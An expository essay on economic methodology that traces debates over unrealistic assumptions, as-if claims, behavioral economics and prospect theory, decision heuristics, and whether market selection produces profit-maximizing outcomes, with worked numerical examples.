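Mäki renamed heuristic assumptions "early-step assumptions", which a modeller makes in one version of a model and relaxes in a later one. Whether an assumption is of this kind depends on what economists do with it, not on the economy being modelled. For example, if a textbook assumes there is no foreign trade, a reader can check whether a later chapter brings trade in. If nobody has written the later version yet, the modeller can only predict, intend or promise that someone will, and Mäki points out that intentions and promises are not straightforwardly true or false.

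He therefore sees a limit to Musgrave's strategy of finding a true claim behind a false sentence. "Trade is negligible" and "the model applies only where trade is negligible" are paraphrases about real economies, and if they are true, they justify using the false sentence. Other claims are about the sentence itself, such as "this is an early step", "this helps students", "this makes the model beautiful" and "this journal won't publish the paper without it". All of these may be true of a model that has nothing to do with any real economy.

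### Assumptions that make a problem soluble

Hindriks (2006), in *Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki typology*, separates a first-order assumption, such as "the budget is balanced", from the second-order assumption that explains why someone makes it. Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, adds tractability to the possible reasons, meaning that the economist would find the problem harder or impossible to solve without the assumption. He proposed that this category replace both Musgrave's heuristic assumptions and Mäki's early steps.

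His main case is the measurement of productivity growth, the part of the growth in output that does not come from using more labour and capital. To calculate it, an economist needs to know marginal cost, which statistical agencies do not record. In 1957 Robert Solow got round this by assuming perfect competition, under which price equals marginal cost, and prices are easy to observe. He also assumed constant returns to scale, so that doubling all inputs doubles output. Productivity growth $t$ is then

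$$t = \Delta q - \alpha \, \Delta n$$

where $\Delta q$ is the growth of output per unit of capital, $\Delta n$ is the growth of labour per unit of capital, and $\alpha$ is labour's share of revenue. If firms have market power and charge $\mu$ times their marginal cost, the formula becomes

$$t = \Delta q - \mu \, \alpha \, \Delta n$$

Suppose that output per unit of capital grows by 3%, labour per unit of capital grows by 4%, and labour's share of revenue is 0.6. Solow's formula gives productivity growth of 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.6%. If firms actually charge 1.25 times their marginal cost, productivity growth is 3 − 1.25 × 0.6 × 4 = 0, so the 0.6% comes entirely from the false assumption.

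Something like this seems to have happened with American data. Productivity measured by Solow's method rose in booms and fell in recessions. In the 1980s, Robert Hall dropped the assumption of perfect competition and argued that market power explained at least part of this pattern. But to estimate $\mu$, he had to assume that productivity growth was constant apart from random deviations. In 1995 Werner Roeger removed that assumption too, by subtracting a price-based measure of productivity growth from Solow's measure so that true productivity growth cancelled out. Using Hall's data, and still assuming constant returns to scale, he found substantially lower mark-ups than Hall had.

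This case is awkward for Friedman because nobody can observe the true mark-up and compare it with the estimates. Roeger could point out that his figures were statistically more significant than Hall's and agreed better with some other studies, but his main argument was that his method needed fewer questionable assumptions. Hindriks concludes that relaxing tractability assumptions is an important way economists make progress. When they cannot check a result directly, the truth of the assumptions is a large part of their evidence for it.

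People can also justify the same assumption in different ways. Hall believed that productivity shocks were not an important source of booms and recessions, so for him constant productivity growth was a negligibility assumption. Economists who thought that these shocks drive the business cycle could accept it only for tractability, if at all.

Mäki objects to merging assumptions made for tractability with those made as early steps in building a model. An economist may leave out trade so that she can solve her equations, then discover that trade hardly affects the result, and so have no reason to put it back. Conversely, textbooks start with a closed economy because it is easier to teach, even though economists can solve the open one. Why someone makes an assumption and whether they should later remove it are separate questions. Fuller (2025) also gives tractability its own category, sorting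 modelling assumptions into substantial ones, which are realistic, and Galilean and tractability assumptions, which are not.

### Falsehoods that are never removed

Musgrave's treatment of heuristic assumptions depends on someone eventually removing them. Deichsel and Pyka (2009), in *A Pragmatic Reading of Friedman's Methodological Essay*, argue that Musgrave gave no reason why a significant theory could not keep them. They point out that Friedman never recommended false negligibility or domain assumptions, which soon produce wrong predictions and so fail his test. But heuristic assumptions guide a whole line of research and can't be compared directly with the facts, so Deichsel and Pyka would judge them only by whether that research is fruitful. They count the assumption that people are rational as heuristic. They add that Musgrave's example, Newton's treatment of planets as points with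 mass but no size, supports Friedman, since a very significant theory relied on it.

The Newton example is weaker than it looks. Newton proved that a sphere whose density depends only on the distance from its centre attracts outside objects exactly as if all its mass were at the centre. Planets are nearly such spheres, so their size is negligible for calculating their orbits. Physicists do take size into account when explaining tides, where it matters. They have kept the false assumption that planets are points because a true negligibility claim supports it. Deichsel and Pyka themselves accept that the rationality assumption often has false implications and does not suit the study of innovation, which amounts to limiting its domain. An economist who intends to keep an assumption permanently cannot defend it as a first step, and needs a negligibility or domain claim instead.

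Mäki also defends permanent falsehoods, but because they help to explain rather than to predict. In *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions* (2019), he discusses the nineteenth-century economist Johann Heinrich von Thünen's model of a single town on a flat plain with uniform soil and climate and no outside contact. Land near the town is expensive, while farmers further out pay more to transport their crops. If they all choose the best location for each use, the land around the town divides into concentric rings. Land use around real cities such as Beijing is far less regular. An economist can explain the real pattern by adding rivers, hills and other towns to the model, and von Thünen's assumptions are then early steps toward a more realistic one. But she can also keep the simple model to show the effect of distance alone, or use it as a benchmark and explain only the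 deviations.

If a model is meant to show one cause at work, even a large prediction error may not matter. This makes the model hard to refute, so the economist needs separate evidence that the cause operates and is important in the real world. Caamaño Alegre quotes Mäki's own warning that economists who leave institutions out when explaining a developing economy may be like biologists who leave out the heart or the brain.

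### What an as-if claim asserts

Musgrave's categories work best for things that a theorist leaves out, such as deficits, trade or air, but the statement that firms calculate their marginal costs adds something to the theory. As Mäki said of Friedman's analogy, the pursuit of profit corresponds to gravity, not the vacuum. Economists usually defend such statements by adding the words "as if", and Musgrave complained that the logic of these words was "terribly unclear".

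Lehtinen (2013), in *Three kinds of 'as-if' claims*, distinguishes the claim that A behaves as if it were B from the underlying attribution that A is B. Whether evidence against the attribution also counts against the as-if claim depends on the speaker's purpose in using "as if".

Some speakers use "as if" to admit a harmless inaccuracy. The economist Alan Kirman described individuals as adaptive rather than optimizing, and wrote that they "only behave 'as if' they optimize". Lehtinen takes this to mean that the model misdescribes people's behaviour without this affecting its results. Evidence that people choose badly does not settle whether the results are affected, so a better test is to replace the optimizers in the model with people who follow some other rule. If the predicted effect of a tax changes, for example, the inaccuracy was not harmless.

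A speaker may also use "as if" to set aside a minor cause while claiming that the description of behaviour is accurate, as in "the ball falls as if it were in a vacuum". Here evidence about the attribution does matter, since the claim is better supported the closer the air pressure is to zero. But it doesn't always matter. At a constant temperature, the pressure of a gas varies inversely with its volume, as if its molecules never collided. The molecules collide all the time, but for each collision that knocks a molecule off its path, another puts a molecule onto it. The claim is supported by this argument, so it doesn't require collisions to be rare.

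Other as-if claims use a false account of the mind to describe behaviour accurately. Friedman's billiard player is an example, and Lehtinen adds one from his simulations of strategic voting, in which people vote for a candidate who is not their favourite. Each simulated voter receives a signal about other people's preferences, such as −0.298234, and converts it into a probability of winning, such as 0.267543, using a formula that takes four pages to derive. Real voters obviously do not calculate this way, but that does not count against the model as long as they deliberate in the way that the political economist Anthony Downs described. Suppose that a voter likes the Right party best, then Center, then Left, and believes that Right is least likely to win. She is more likely to switch to Center if she abhors Left than if she is almost indifferent between Left and Center.

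Evidence that voters do no arithmetic is therefore irrelevant to Lehtinen's model, but evidence that they never consider who can win would be damaging. He asserts that Downs's account is true of strategic voters but does not test it in the paper. For the billiard player, the relevant evidence is how well the shots match the calculation. For firms, it is how closely their behaviour matches profit maximization, along with any general reason, such as selection, to expect a match.

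Finally, a speaker may take no stand on the mind. When the economist Ken Binmore writes that an imaginary person, Eve, chooses as though she were maximizing expected utility, he means only that her preferences or choices meet the consistency conditions of a representation theorem like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. He would say this even if Eve deliberately pursued as much satisfaction as possible. A loop in her preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, would refute the claim, but her own account of how she decides would not. If Eve tried to calculate expected utilities and got her sums wrong, she might violate the conditions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett is similarly neutral when he treats things as if they had beliefs and desires. Engineers designed the thermostat to behave as if it wanted to keep the temperature fixed, and it behaves that way whether or not it can want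 anything.

Lehtinen's voters and Binmore's Eve both maximize expected utility, but different evidence is relevant to each. Lehtinen's results do not depend on whether voters meet the consistency conditions. Even if voters did meet them, this would not show that they deliberate as Downs described.

An as-if claim does not explain why the behaviour matches the description. The thermostat's behaviour matches because of its design, and the voters' because of their deliberation, but these explanations are not part of the as-if claim and have to be added separately. Without such an explanation, there is little reason to expect the match to continue in new conditions. Lehtinen never used the words "as if" in his papers on voting because he feared economists would take them as an admission that his model described voters' behaviour inaccurately.

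## The challenge from behavioral economics

Friedman told critics to judge the maximizing model by whether its predictions fail rather than by its assumptions. From the 1970s on, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found many failed predictions, and their results helped establish behavioral economics, which brings psychology into economic models. Behavioral economists argue that expected utility theory often predicts choices wrongly, and Friedman's own standard obliges him to answer that objection. Many of them also want economists to model the real causes of choice, which his standard does not require.

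### Choices that no utility function fits

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky adapted two problems that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. Seventy-two people answered each problem, choosing between imaginary gambles with prizes in Israeli pounds.

| Problem | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
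| 1 | B: 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| 2 | C: 33% chance of 2,500, 67% chance of nothing | 83% |
| 2 | D: 34% chance of 2,400, 66% chance of nothing | 17% |

Suppose that someone who maximizes expected utility makes both majority choices. Preferring B to A means that

$$u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.66\,u(2400) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

Subtracting $0.66\,u(2400)$ from both sides leaves

$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

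Preferring C to D means that

$$0.33\,u(2500) + 0.67\,u(0) > 0.34\,u(2400) + 0.66\,u(0)$$

and subtracting $0.66\,u(0)$ from both sides leaves

$$0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.34\,u(2400)$$

This is the opposite of what the choice of B implied. The contradiction doesn't depend on how much the person likes money or dislikes risk, so choosing another utility function cannot remove it. The two choices together violate the independence axiom. Problem 2 is Problem 1 with a 66% chance of 2,400 replaced by a 66% chance of nothing in both options, and independence implies that making the same change to both options should not affect the choice. Carelessness is not a good explanation either, because it would pull both results towards an even split without reversing the majority.

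Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, found the same pattern among professionals. They offered 156 money managers hypothetical bets on how far the Dow Jones index would move by the next day. In one problem, 68% preferred a sure $25,000 to a bet that would pay $25,000, nothing or $75,000, depending on the movement. A second problem was the same, except that both options paid nothing in the case where both had paid $25,000. Here 77% chose the bet with the $75,000 prize. Making both choices violates independence, and 53% of the managers did so. So did 46% of 98 Stanford students who bet on a football game for prizes of up to $30, with one in ten of them playing for real money.

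The wording of a problem can change which option most people choose. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose to save 200 for certain. Another group of 155 chose between the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain outcome.

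A utility function over numbers of survivors gives each number a single value, so it cannot produce this reversal. A defender could treat "200 saved" and "400 dead" as different outcomes with different utilities. But if any change of wording can create a new outcome, expected utility theory is compatible with every pattern of choice. Friedman objected to theories that no evidence could contradict.

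In *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?* (1998), the economist Terrance Odean studied 10,000 accounts at an American discount broker between 1987 and 1993. On days when investors sold shares, they sold 14.8% of their holdings that had gained value since purchase, but only 9.8% of those that had lost value. An investor who cares only about future wealth has no reason to favour selling winners because of what they cost, and American tax law gives a reason to sell losers. Over the following year, the winners that investors sold returned an average of 3.4 percentage points more than the losers they kept.

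### Do experience and stakes remove the errors?

Friedman tested the theory of the firm on markets, so a defender can say that answers to unfamiliar puzzles fall outside what the theory is meant to explain. On this defence, people in a market learn to choose better because they repeat their decisions, see the results and lose money when they choose badly. Selection and aggregation are separate defences, under which markets might produce maximizing results even if nobody learns.

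The evidence on stakes does not help defenders of as-if rationality. According to Tversky and Kahneman, experimenters have confirmed the main violations with real as well as hypothetical payoffs. Most of the real payoffs were small, but the investors Odean studied had their own savings at risk.

Experience seems to matter more. In 2003 the economist John List published a study of the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it. At a sports-card show, he recruited 74 professional dealers and 74 ordinary visitors. Each filled in a questionnaire and received one of two baseball souvenirs at random as payment, either a ticket stub from a record-breaking game or a certificate commemorating a pitcher's 300th win. List then offered everyone the chance to swap.

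If owning an object doesn't change its appeal, about half of the participants should swap, whichever souvenir is more popular. Suppose 80% of people prefer the ticket stub. Then 20% of those who received the stub will want to swap, as will 80% of those who received the certificate, which averages to 50% if the groups are the same size. But 45% of the dealers swapped, and only 23% of the visitors. Among visitors who made at least six trades a month, 47% swapped, compared with 7% of the other visitors.

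This fits the claim that markets teach people to behave like the ideal agent, but it could also arise because people who are less attached to their possessions trade more and are more likely to become dealers. List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, addressed this with a field experiment that assigned participants market experience instead of letting them choose how much to get. He concluded that experience alone can eliminate the effect.

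Other errors have been more persistent. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found in 2003 that irrelevant numbers influenced how much people said they would pay for something, and that this influence persisted in repeated markets. List reported in 2002 that professional card dealers could value a set of cards less than a smaller set it contained. It is also unclear how experience removes the endowment effect. The visitors who overcame it in 2003 traded heavily and typically had years of practice, whereas most people choose a pension or buy a house only a few times in their lives.

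In Musgrave's terms, List's results support a domain assumption. They may justify using the standard model for experienced traders of familiar goods, but they don't justify using it for first-time buyers. Tversky and Kahneman similarly wrote in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) that anyone who wants to keep the rational model as a description must validate the "bolstering assumptions" that support it.

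Learning also requires that errors have consequences. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, point out that researchers have documented hundreds of violations of the axioms but have almost never checked whether violators end up poorer, less healthy or less happy. In experiments by Berg and colleagues, people who violated expected utility theory earned more money than those who obeyed it. Higher earnings don't show that they chose better, since someone who takes bigger risks may earn more on average and still dislike the risk. But if a violation does people little or no harm, they have little reason to unlearn it.

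### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky wanted a model that would predict the choices expected utility theory got wrong. In their model, prospect theory, a person frames a problem by deciding what counts as a gain or a loss, and then evaluates the options. A value function $v$ replaces the utility of final wealth and measures gains and losses from a reference point, often what the person has now. A weighting function $w$ replaces the probabilities with decision weights.

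Tversky and Kahneman assumed that the effect of each extra dollar shrinks as one moves away from the reference point, and that losses matter more than equal gains. They fitted formulas to the choices of 25 graduate students. For the median student, the value function was

$$v(x) = x^{0.88} \text{ for gains}, \qquad v(x) = -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} \text{ for losses}$$

and the weighting function was

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

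with $\gamma = 0.61$ for gains and $0.69$ for losses. For gains, this turns a probability of 1% into a weight of 0.055, 50% into 0.42 and 99% into 0.91. Moving from 99% to certainty therefore makes a much bigger difference than moving from 33% to 34%.

Take a coin toss that wins $150 on heads and loses $100 on tails. On average it yields $25. The value of the gain is $150^{0.88} = 82.2$, and the value of the loss is $-2.25 \times 100^{0.88} = -129.5$. The weights for a 50% chance are 0.421 for the gain and 0.454 for the loss, so the value of the toss is

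$$0.421 \times 82.2 - 0.454 \times 129.5 = -24.2$$

Declining it has a value of 0, so the model predicts that the person will decline.

The same formulas reproduce the majority choices in the Allais problems. It helps to rescale values so that winning 2,400 is worth 1, which makes winning 2,500 worth 1.037. The 1992 version of the theory, called cumulative prospect theory, applies the weighting function to the probability of doing at least as well as a given prize. In option A, the chance of winning 2,500 is 33%, which gives that prize a weight of $w(0.33) = 0.334$. The chance of winning at least 2,400 is 99%, so the weight of the 2,400 prize is $w(0.99) - w(0.33) = 0.912 - 0.334 = 0.578$. The value of A is then

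$$0.334 \times 1.037 + 0.578 \times 1 = 0.924$$

This is less than 1, the value of B, so the person takes the sure thing. In Problem 2, C is worth $0.334 \times 1.037 = 0.346$ and D is worth $w(0.34) = 0.339$, so the person takes C. In both problems the person chooses as most of the 72 respondents did.

The value function can also account for the disease problem. Someone who reads about lives saved may treat them as gains compared with 600 deaths and choose the safe programme, while someone who reads about deaths may treat them as losses compared with no deaths and gamble. But to predict the choice, an economist has to know which reference point people will adopt without inferring it from the choice itself, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had no formal theory of framing.

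### Are behavioral models as-if models too?

Prospect theory predicts choices that expected utility theory cannot, which is an improvement by Friedman's standard of predictive accuracy. Many behavioral economists claim that such models do more than predict. Colin Camerer and George Loewenstein wrote in 2004 that economists should ultimately judge a theory by how accurately it identifies "the actual causes of behavior". By that standard, accurate prediction would not be enough, and it would also matter whether anyone chooses in the way prospect theory describes.

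Berg and Gigerenzer think hardly anyone makes decisions by the procedure in prospect theory. If it were a process model, a person would have to transform every outcome and probability, multiply each transformed outcome by its transformed probability, and add the results. This is the procedure of expected utility theory with extra steps. Berg and Gigerenzer describe the history of these theories as a "repair program". Economists first assumed that people maximize expected money. When that failed, Bernoulli transformed money into utility. When people's choices in Allais's problems contradicted expected utility theory, Kahneman and Tversky transformed the probabilities as well. Each time, theorists kept the weighting and adding without finding out whether people actually do it.

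In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman changed how the weights in prospect theory work, partly because the 1979 formula could rank an option above one that was plainly better, which many theorists found unacceptable. The new formula rules this out, so it can no longer explain experiments in which people choose the worse option because the way the problem is presented hides that it is worse.

Berg and Gigerenzer find the same pattern in other well-known behavioral models. David Laibson's 1997 model of impulsiveness starts with a consumer who maximizes the sum of present and future utility, discounted for delay, and multiplies everything after the present by one more number, $\beta$. If $\beta$ is below 1, the consumer favours the present. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model of fairness has weights for having less than another person and for having more. For two people, with $x$ for one's own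 payoff and $y$ for the other's, utility is

$$U = x - \alpha \max(y - x,\, 0) - \beta \max(x - y,\, 0)$$

where $\beta$ is now the weight on being ahead. Consider an experiment in which one person proposes how to split $10 and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. With $\alpha = 1$, an offer of $2 is worth $2 - (8 - 2) = -4$ to the responder, who does better to refuse. Berg and Gigerenzer object that this is close to circular. The economist observes a refusal, infers that $\alpha$ is positive, and then cites $\alpha$ to explain the refusal.

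The reasoning is no longer circular if a researcher estimates the fairness model's $\alpha$ once and uses it to predict what people will do in a different experiment. Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked complained that Fehr and Schmidt had used different values for different sets of data. Adding parameters makes it easier to fit choices already made. The fairness model becomes the selfish model when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0, so with freely chosen parameters it can never fit worse. Its better fit is therefore weak evidence for it, and the same caution applies to researchers who fit prospect theory to language models.

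Berg and Gigerenzer cite a study of 100 pairs of gambles that shows how much better a model can fit choices than predict them. Cumulative prospect theory matched the majority's choice in 99% of the pairs when its parameters were fitted to these choices, but in only 75% with the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman had estimated in 1992.

### The case for heuristics

Gigerenzer and his colleagues propose that people use heuristics, simple rules that ignore much of the available information. (Musgrave's "heuristic assumptions" are unrelated. They are simplifications made by the theorist, whereas these are rules the decision-maker is supposed to follow.) One of these rules, the priority heuristic, chooses between two gambles for gains in this order:

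1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, choose the gamble with the better worst outcome.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble where the worst outcome is less likely.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the larger best outcome.
4. If the best outcomes are equal, choose the gamble where the best outcome is more likely.

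In the first Allais problem, the worst outcomes are 0 and 2,400. They differ by more than 250, a tenth of the largest prize, so the rule picks B. In the second problem, both worst outcomes are 0 and their chances are 67% and 66%, too close to decide the choice, so the rule compares the best outcomes and picks C, because 2,500 is more than 2,400. The rule gives both majority choices without weighting or adding anything. It matched the majority in 85% of the 100 pairs of gambles with no parameters to adjust, compared with 75% for cumulative prospect theory with its 1992 parameters.

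That is a good result for the heuristic, though it comes from the heuristic's inventors. It is also the kind of evidence that Friedman asked for. It shows that people choose as if they followed the four steps, but a rival procedure might lead to the same choices. To show that people follow the steps, researchers need evidence besides the choices, such as which information people look up and in what order. Berg and Gigerenzer cite a 1989 review of such studies, which found clear evidence that people use rules in which a strength on one feature cannot make up for a weakness on another. The review found evidence of weighting and adding only in tasks with few options and features.

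Shopping for a house shows why this might be so. To rank $N$ houses on $K$ features by trading every feature off against the others, a buyer needs $KN(N-1)/2$ comparisons, or 1,900 for 20 houses with 10 features each. A buyer who begins by rejecting every house under 2,000 square feet has far fewer to make. The two procedures also lead to different predictions. In the usual utility function, a low enough price makes up for any lack of space, so cutting the price of a small house should eventually attract the buyer, but a price cut won't attract a buyer who has already rejected the house for its size.

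Berg and Gigerenzer make the same argument with an example similar to Friedman's billiard player. They write that a baseball player catches a fly ball by waiting until it is high, fixing his gaze on it, and running so that the angle of his gaze stays nearly constant, which brings him to where the ball lands. An as-if model would say that he catches it as if he calculated its path from its speed, spin and the wind. Both accounts explain the catch, but only the description of the process also predicts that fielders will often run backwards and then forwards, and that experts will be poor at pointing to where the ball will land. The two accounts also differ on what would help the player. Someone who believed he made the calculation might put a screen in the outfield to display the wind speed, while the description of the process suggests that good eyesight and fast running would help more.

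### Moscati's answer

Moscati agrees with Berg and Gigerenzer about prospect theory, but applies their criticism of it to heuristics as well. If prospect theory describes how people decide, its weighting function is especially puzzling. A person whose function is $w(p) = p^2$ gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.25. She must know that the chance is 50% to convert it, so she must also know that she is about to use a distorted number. The weights make more sense as the economist's way of describing her choices.

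The priority heuristic is easier, but Moscati argues that even this is too demanding for people. Its inventors say that people don't use it when one gamble is better at every level of winnings, or when one has at least twice the expected value of the other. A person would first have to check whether either is true, which includes calculating and comparing both expected values, and then work out a tenth of the largest prize. Moscati says that we do not notice ourselves doing any of this, and that research on mental arithmetic shows that people struggle with simple sums. The heuristic also ignores all outcomes between the best and the worst, but experiments indicate that people take them into account.

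He sees a trade-off between how well a rule fits people's choices and how believable it is that they use it. People could easily follow the rule "choose the gamble with the best worst outcome", but it fits their choices poorly. Theorists can make a rule cover more choices by adding steps and conditions, but this makes it less believable that people follow it. One heuristic for choosing between money now and money later requires a formula with five parameters, about as hard to calculate as the formulas it was meant to replace.

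According to Moscati, replying that the mind performs these calculations unconsciously just restates the as-if claim. Nobody can observe the supposed calculations by introspection, so the only support for them is that the model fits people's choices, which is also the only support an as-if model has.

This part of his argument is too hasty. Fielders cannot say where the ball will land either, but researchers can film how they run. Eye movements and the order in which people look up information can also favour one account of an unconscious process over another. His objection that the steps are too demanding works best against the elaborate models he examines in detail, and has little force against the house buyer's cut-off or the fielder's gaze.

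Moscati does not conclude that economists should give up these models. Unlike a strict instrumentalist, he thinks they can explain choices as well as predict them. A story about a fictional mechanism can help theorists organize what they know, work out what would happen if part of the mechanism changed, find ways to influence behaviour, and repair a model that fails. He limits this view to decision theory in its present state. Economists and psychologists attribute the same choices to preferences, heuristics, personality or emotions, and he sees no good way yet to tell which of these produce them. He rejects Mäki's view that a model can isolate a real mechanism, because theorists would first need to know roughly what the mechanism was.

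Yet Moscati requires as-if models to fit what people choose. He notes that decision theorists of every school test their models on observed choices, and that rivals to expected utility theory emerged because it failed such tests. The Allais choices therefore count against the theory by the standards of Friedman, Camerer and Loewenstein, Gigerenzer and Moscati alike. Camerer and Loewenstein would also count evidence that people do not calculate against a model that predicts well, but Friedman and Moscati would not. Even so, the examples of the fielder and the house buyer give Friedman's followers a reason to study how people choose, because doing so can show them where a model's predictions might fail.

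## How markets could produce maximizing results without maximizers

In *The Market*, List and Millimet (2004) found considerable evidence that market experience makes individuals more rational. Economists have also described two ways a market could behave as maximizing models predict even if nobody in it learned anything. One is selection, in which firms act by habit or chance, but who is in the market changes as the profitable ones grow and the rest shrink. The other is aggregation under constraints, which works even if everyone stays in the market. Individuals make mistakes in different directions, and their budgets or the rules of trading shape their combined behavior.

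### Selection without foresight

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian doubted that "maximize profit" could guide a firm. He pointed out that a firm that cannot foresee the future has to choose between overlapping distributions of possible profits. One plan may have both a higher average profit and a higher chance of ruin. Afterwards, however, anyone can see which firms made money, and those firms stay in business. Alchian proposed that economists predict which kinds of firm will survive, whatever the firms intend.

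Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, and no traveller knows which. An economist who does know can predict where the traffic will soon be, because travellers on the other roads will run out of petrol. If the stations move to another road, the traffic will move too, even though no traveller has changed route.

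Alchian applied this to the dispute about marginal analysis that Lester and Machlup had begun. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells a surveyor that he has not adjusted his workforce. The firms that already used less labour per machine now have lower costs than their rivals and a better chance of surviving. The average surviving firm will therefore use less labour, as marginal analysis predicts, even if every answer in the survey was true.

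Levallois (2009), in *One analogy can hide another*, argues that the logic of Alchian's argument comes from statistical mechanics, although the argument sounds biological. In statistical mechanics, physicists predict the behaviour of a gas without following each molecule, a comparison Alchian made in a footnote. His prediction is about the population of firms, and no particular firm has to change for it to come true.

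### How fast selection works, and what it selects

Suppose that two firms start at the same size. One has habits that make it grow by 5% a period, and the other has habits that make it grow by 3%. After $t$ periods, the faster firm's share of the market is

$$s(t) = \frac{1.05^t}{1.05^t + 1.03^t}$$

The faster firm's share of the market is 55% after 10 periods, 72% after 50, 87% after 100 and 99% after about 240. Nobody at the firm needs to know why its habits work, and an economist who models the whole market as if it followed those habits will make smaller errors over time.

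The faster firm need not be a maximizer, though. Another way of running the business might yield growth of 8%, but selection cannot favour it until a firm tries it. If a firm using it enters after period 100 with 1% of the market, it will need nearly 160 more periods to overtake the leader. If a period is a year, most technologies will be obsolete by then.

Alchian stressed that firms survive by making positive profits, which requires them only to do better than their actual competitors. "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits", he wrote. Stephen Enke replied in 1951 that under strong competition, only firms that have almost or completely optimized, by luck or skill, will earn enough to survive in the long run. His argument works if some firm has found the best method and conditions stay the same while that method spreads.

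Conditions often change before selection has finished. If the two firms' growth rates swap after 50 periods, the leader's share climbs to 72% and then falls back to 50% by period 100. Alchian thought that firms also adapt deliberately, by copying successful rivals and by trial and error, but he doubted that this would lead them to the optimum. He compared such a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can crawl to the top of one rock, but to reach the top of the mound it may first have to go down. When the environment changes, a firm cannot tell whether its last change was an improvement, because it has nothing to compare the result with.

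A long life does not prove that a firm has good habits either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing. Similarly, one cannot infer skill from a company's having lasted a hundred years without knowing how many companies started.

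Vromen (2011) observes in *Allusions to Evolution* that Alchian warned economists on these grounds against too much confidence in profit maximization, while Friedman used selection to increase their confidence in it. Alchian thought an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in arguing that firms' responses to change converge on what the firms would have chosen with perfect foresight.

### Where selection fails to favour maximizers

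Selection works only if firms' habits last. If firms made every decision by tossing a coin each period, a firm's past growth would not help predict its next decision, and a market of past winners would perform no better than a market of newcomers. Sidney Winter raised this problem in 1964 for Friedman's version of the argument, which allowed that firms might act by chance.

The selection argument also needs competition. Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that animals compete because they produce more offspring than their surroundings can feed, whereas firms compete because people start and expand them in pursuit of profit. A theory that removes this motive needs another explanation for why competition is fierce enough to drive any firm out of business.

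Profits must also turn into growth. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe models by Winter and Richard Nelson in which firms expand by reinvesting their earnings. If prices are fixed and the same technology is open to everyone, firms in the long run behave as if they all maximized profit. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner reached a different result in 1999 for firms with uncertain earnings. To maximize the expected value of their dividends, owners should withdraw any earnings that would raise the firm's reserves above a certain level. Because the reserves never exceed that level, a long enough run of losses will bankrupt the firm. Owners who withdraw less have a firm that is worth less to them but more likely to survive.

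Large firms complicate this further, because their output affects the price. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that a firm with this market power may improve its relative chances of survival by sacrificing profit, if doing so hurts its maximizing competitors more than itself. He called this behaviour spiteful. For example, suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 10 a unit, and each unit sells for 100 minus their total output.

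| Case | Output of A | Output of B | Price | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each maximizes profit, given the other's output | 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| B expands and A does not react | 30 | 45 | 25 | 450 | 675 |
| A reacts by maximizing its profit again | 22.5 | 45 | 32.5 | 506 | 1,013 |
| A copies B | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

When B expands, it loses 225 in profit and A loses 450. If lenders abandon whichever firm is doing worse, expanding makes B safer even though it earns less. If A then responds by maximizing its own profit, B does even better. A can catch up by copying B, but then the price falls to cost and neither firm makes a profit. An economist who assumed that the survivors were two profit maximizers would predict a price of 40 but observe one of 10. A wheat farmer cannot use this strategy, because one farm's output has no noticeable effect on the price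 of wheat.

Small firms also affect prices when many of them grow or shrink together. Nelson and Winter noticed that this could change which habits are most profitable. Suppose some firms rely on machines and others on labour. As the machine users prosper and expand, they may bid up the price of machines until the labour users become more profitable, and the advantage may later return to the machine users. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, modelled an economy in which prices respond this way. If firms can grow only by reinvesting their earnings, selection favours profit maximizers, as Friedman said. But the economy may not settle into the efficient equilibrium that economists derive by assuming all firms maximize profit, and inefficient firms can even displace efficient ones. If firms can also raise money from investors, selection may not favour maximizers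 at all.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans had anticipated this problem in 1957. He argued that economists who believe in selection should model the selection process itself instead of citing it to defend a model that leaves it out. The 2002 results support his argument because they show that an economist can be right about which firms survive and still be wrong about prices and output.

### Do markets select investors with accurate beliefs?

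If all investors were rational and well informed, they would never fund a firm that failed to maximize profit, so selection would have no such firms to eliminate. If some investors are not, the survival of badly run firms depends on whether the investors who back them keep their money. Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that these investors would lose it. Traders who forecast better than average would accumulate wealth, which would give their forecasts more weight and bring prices closer to true values.

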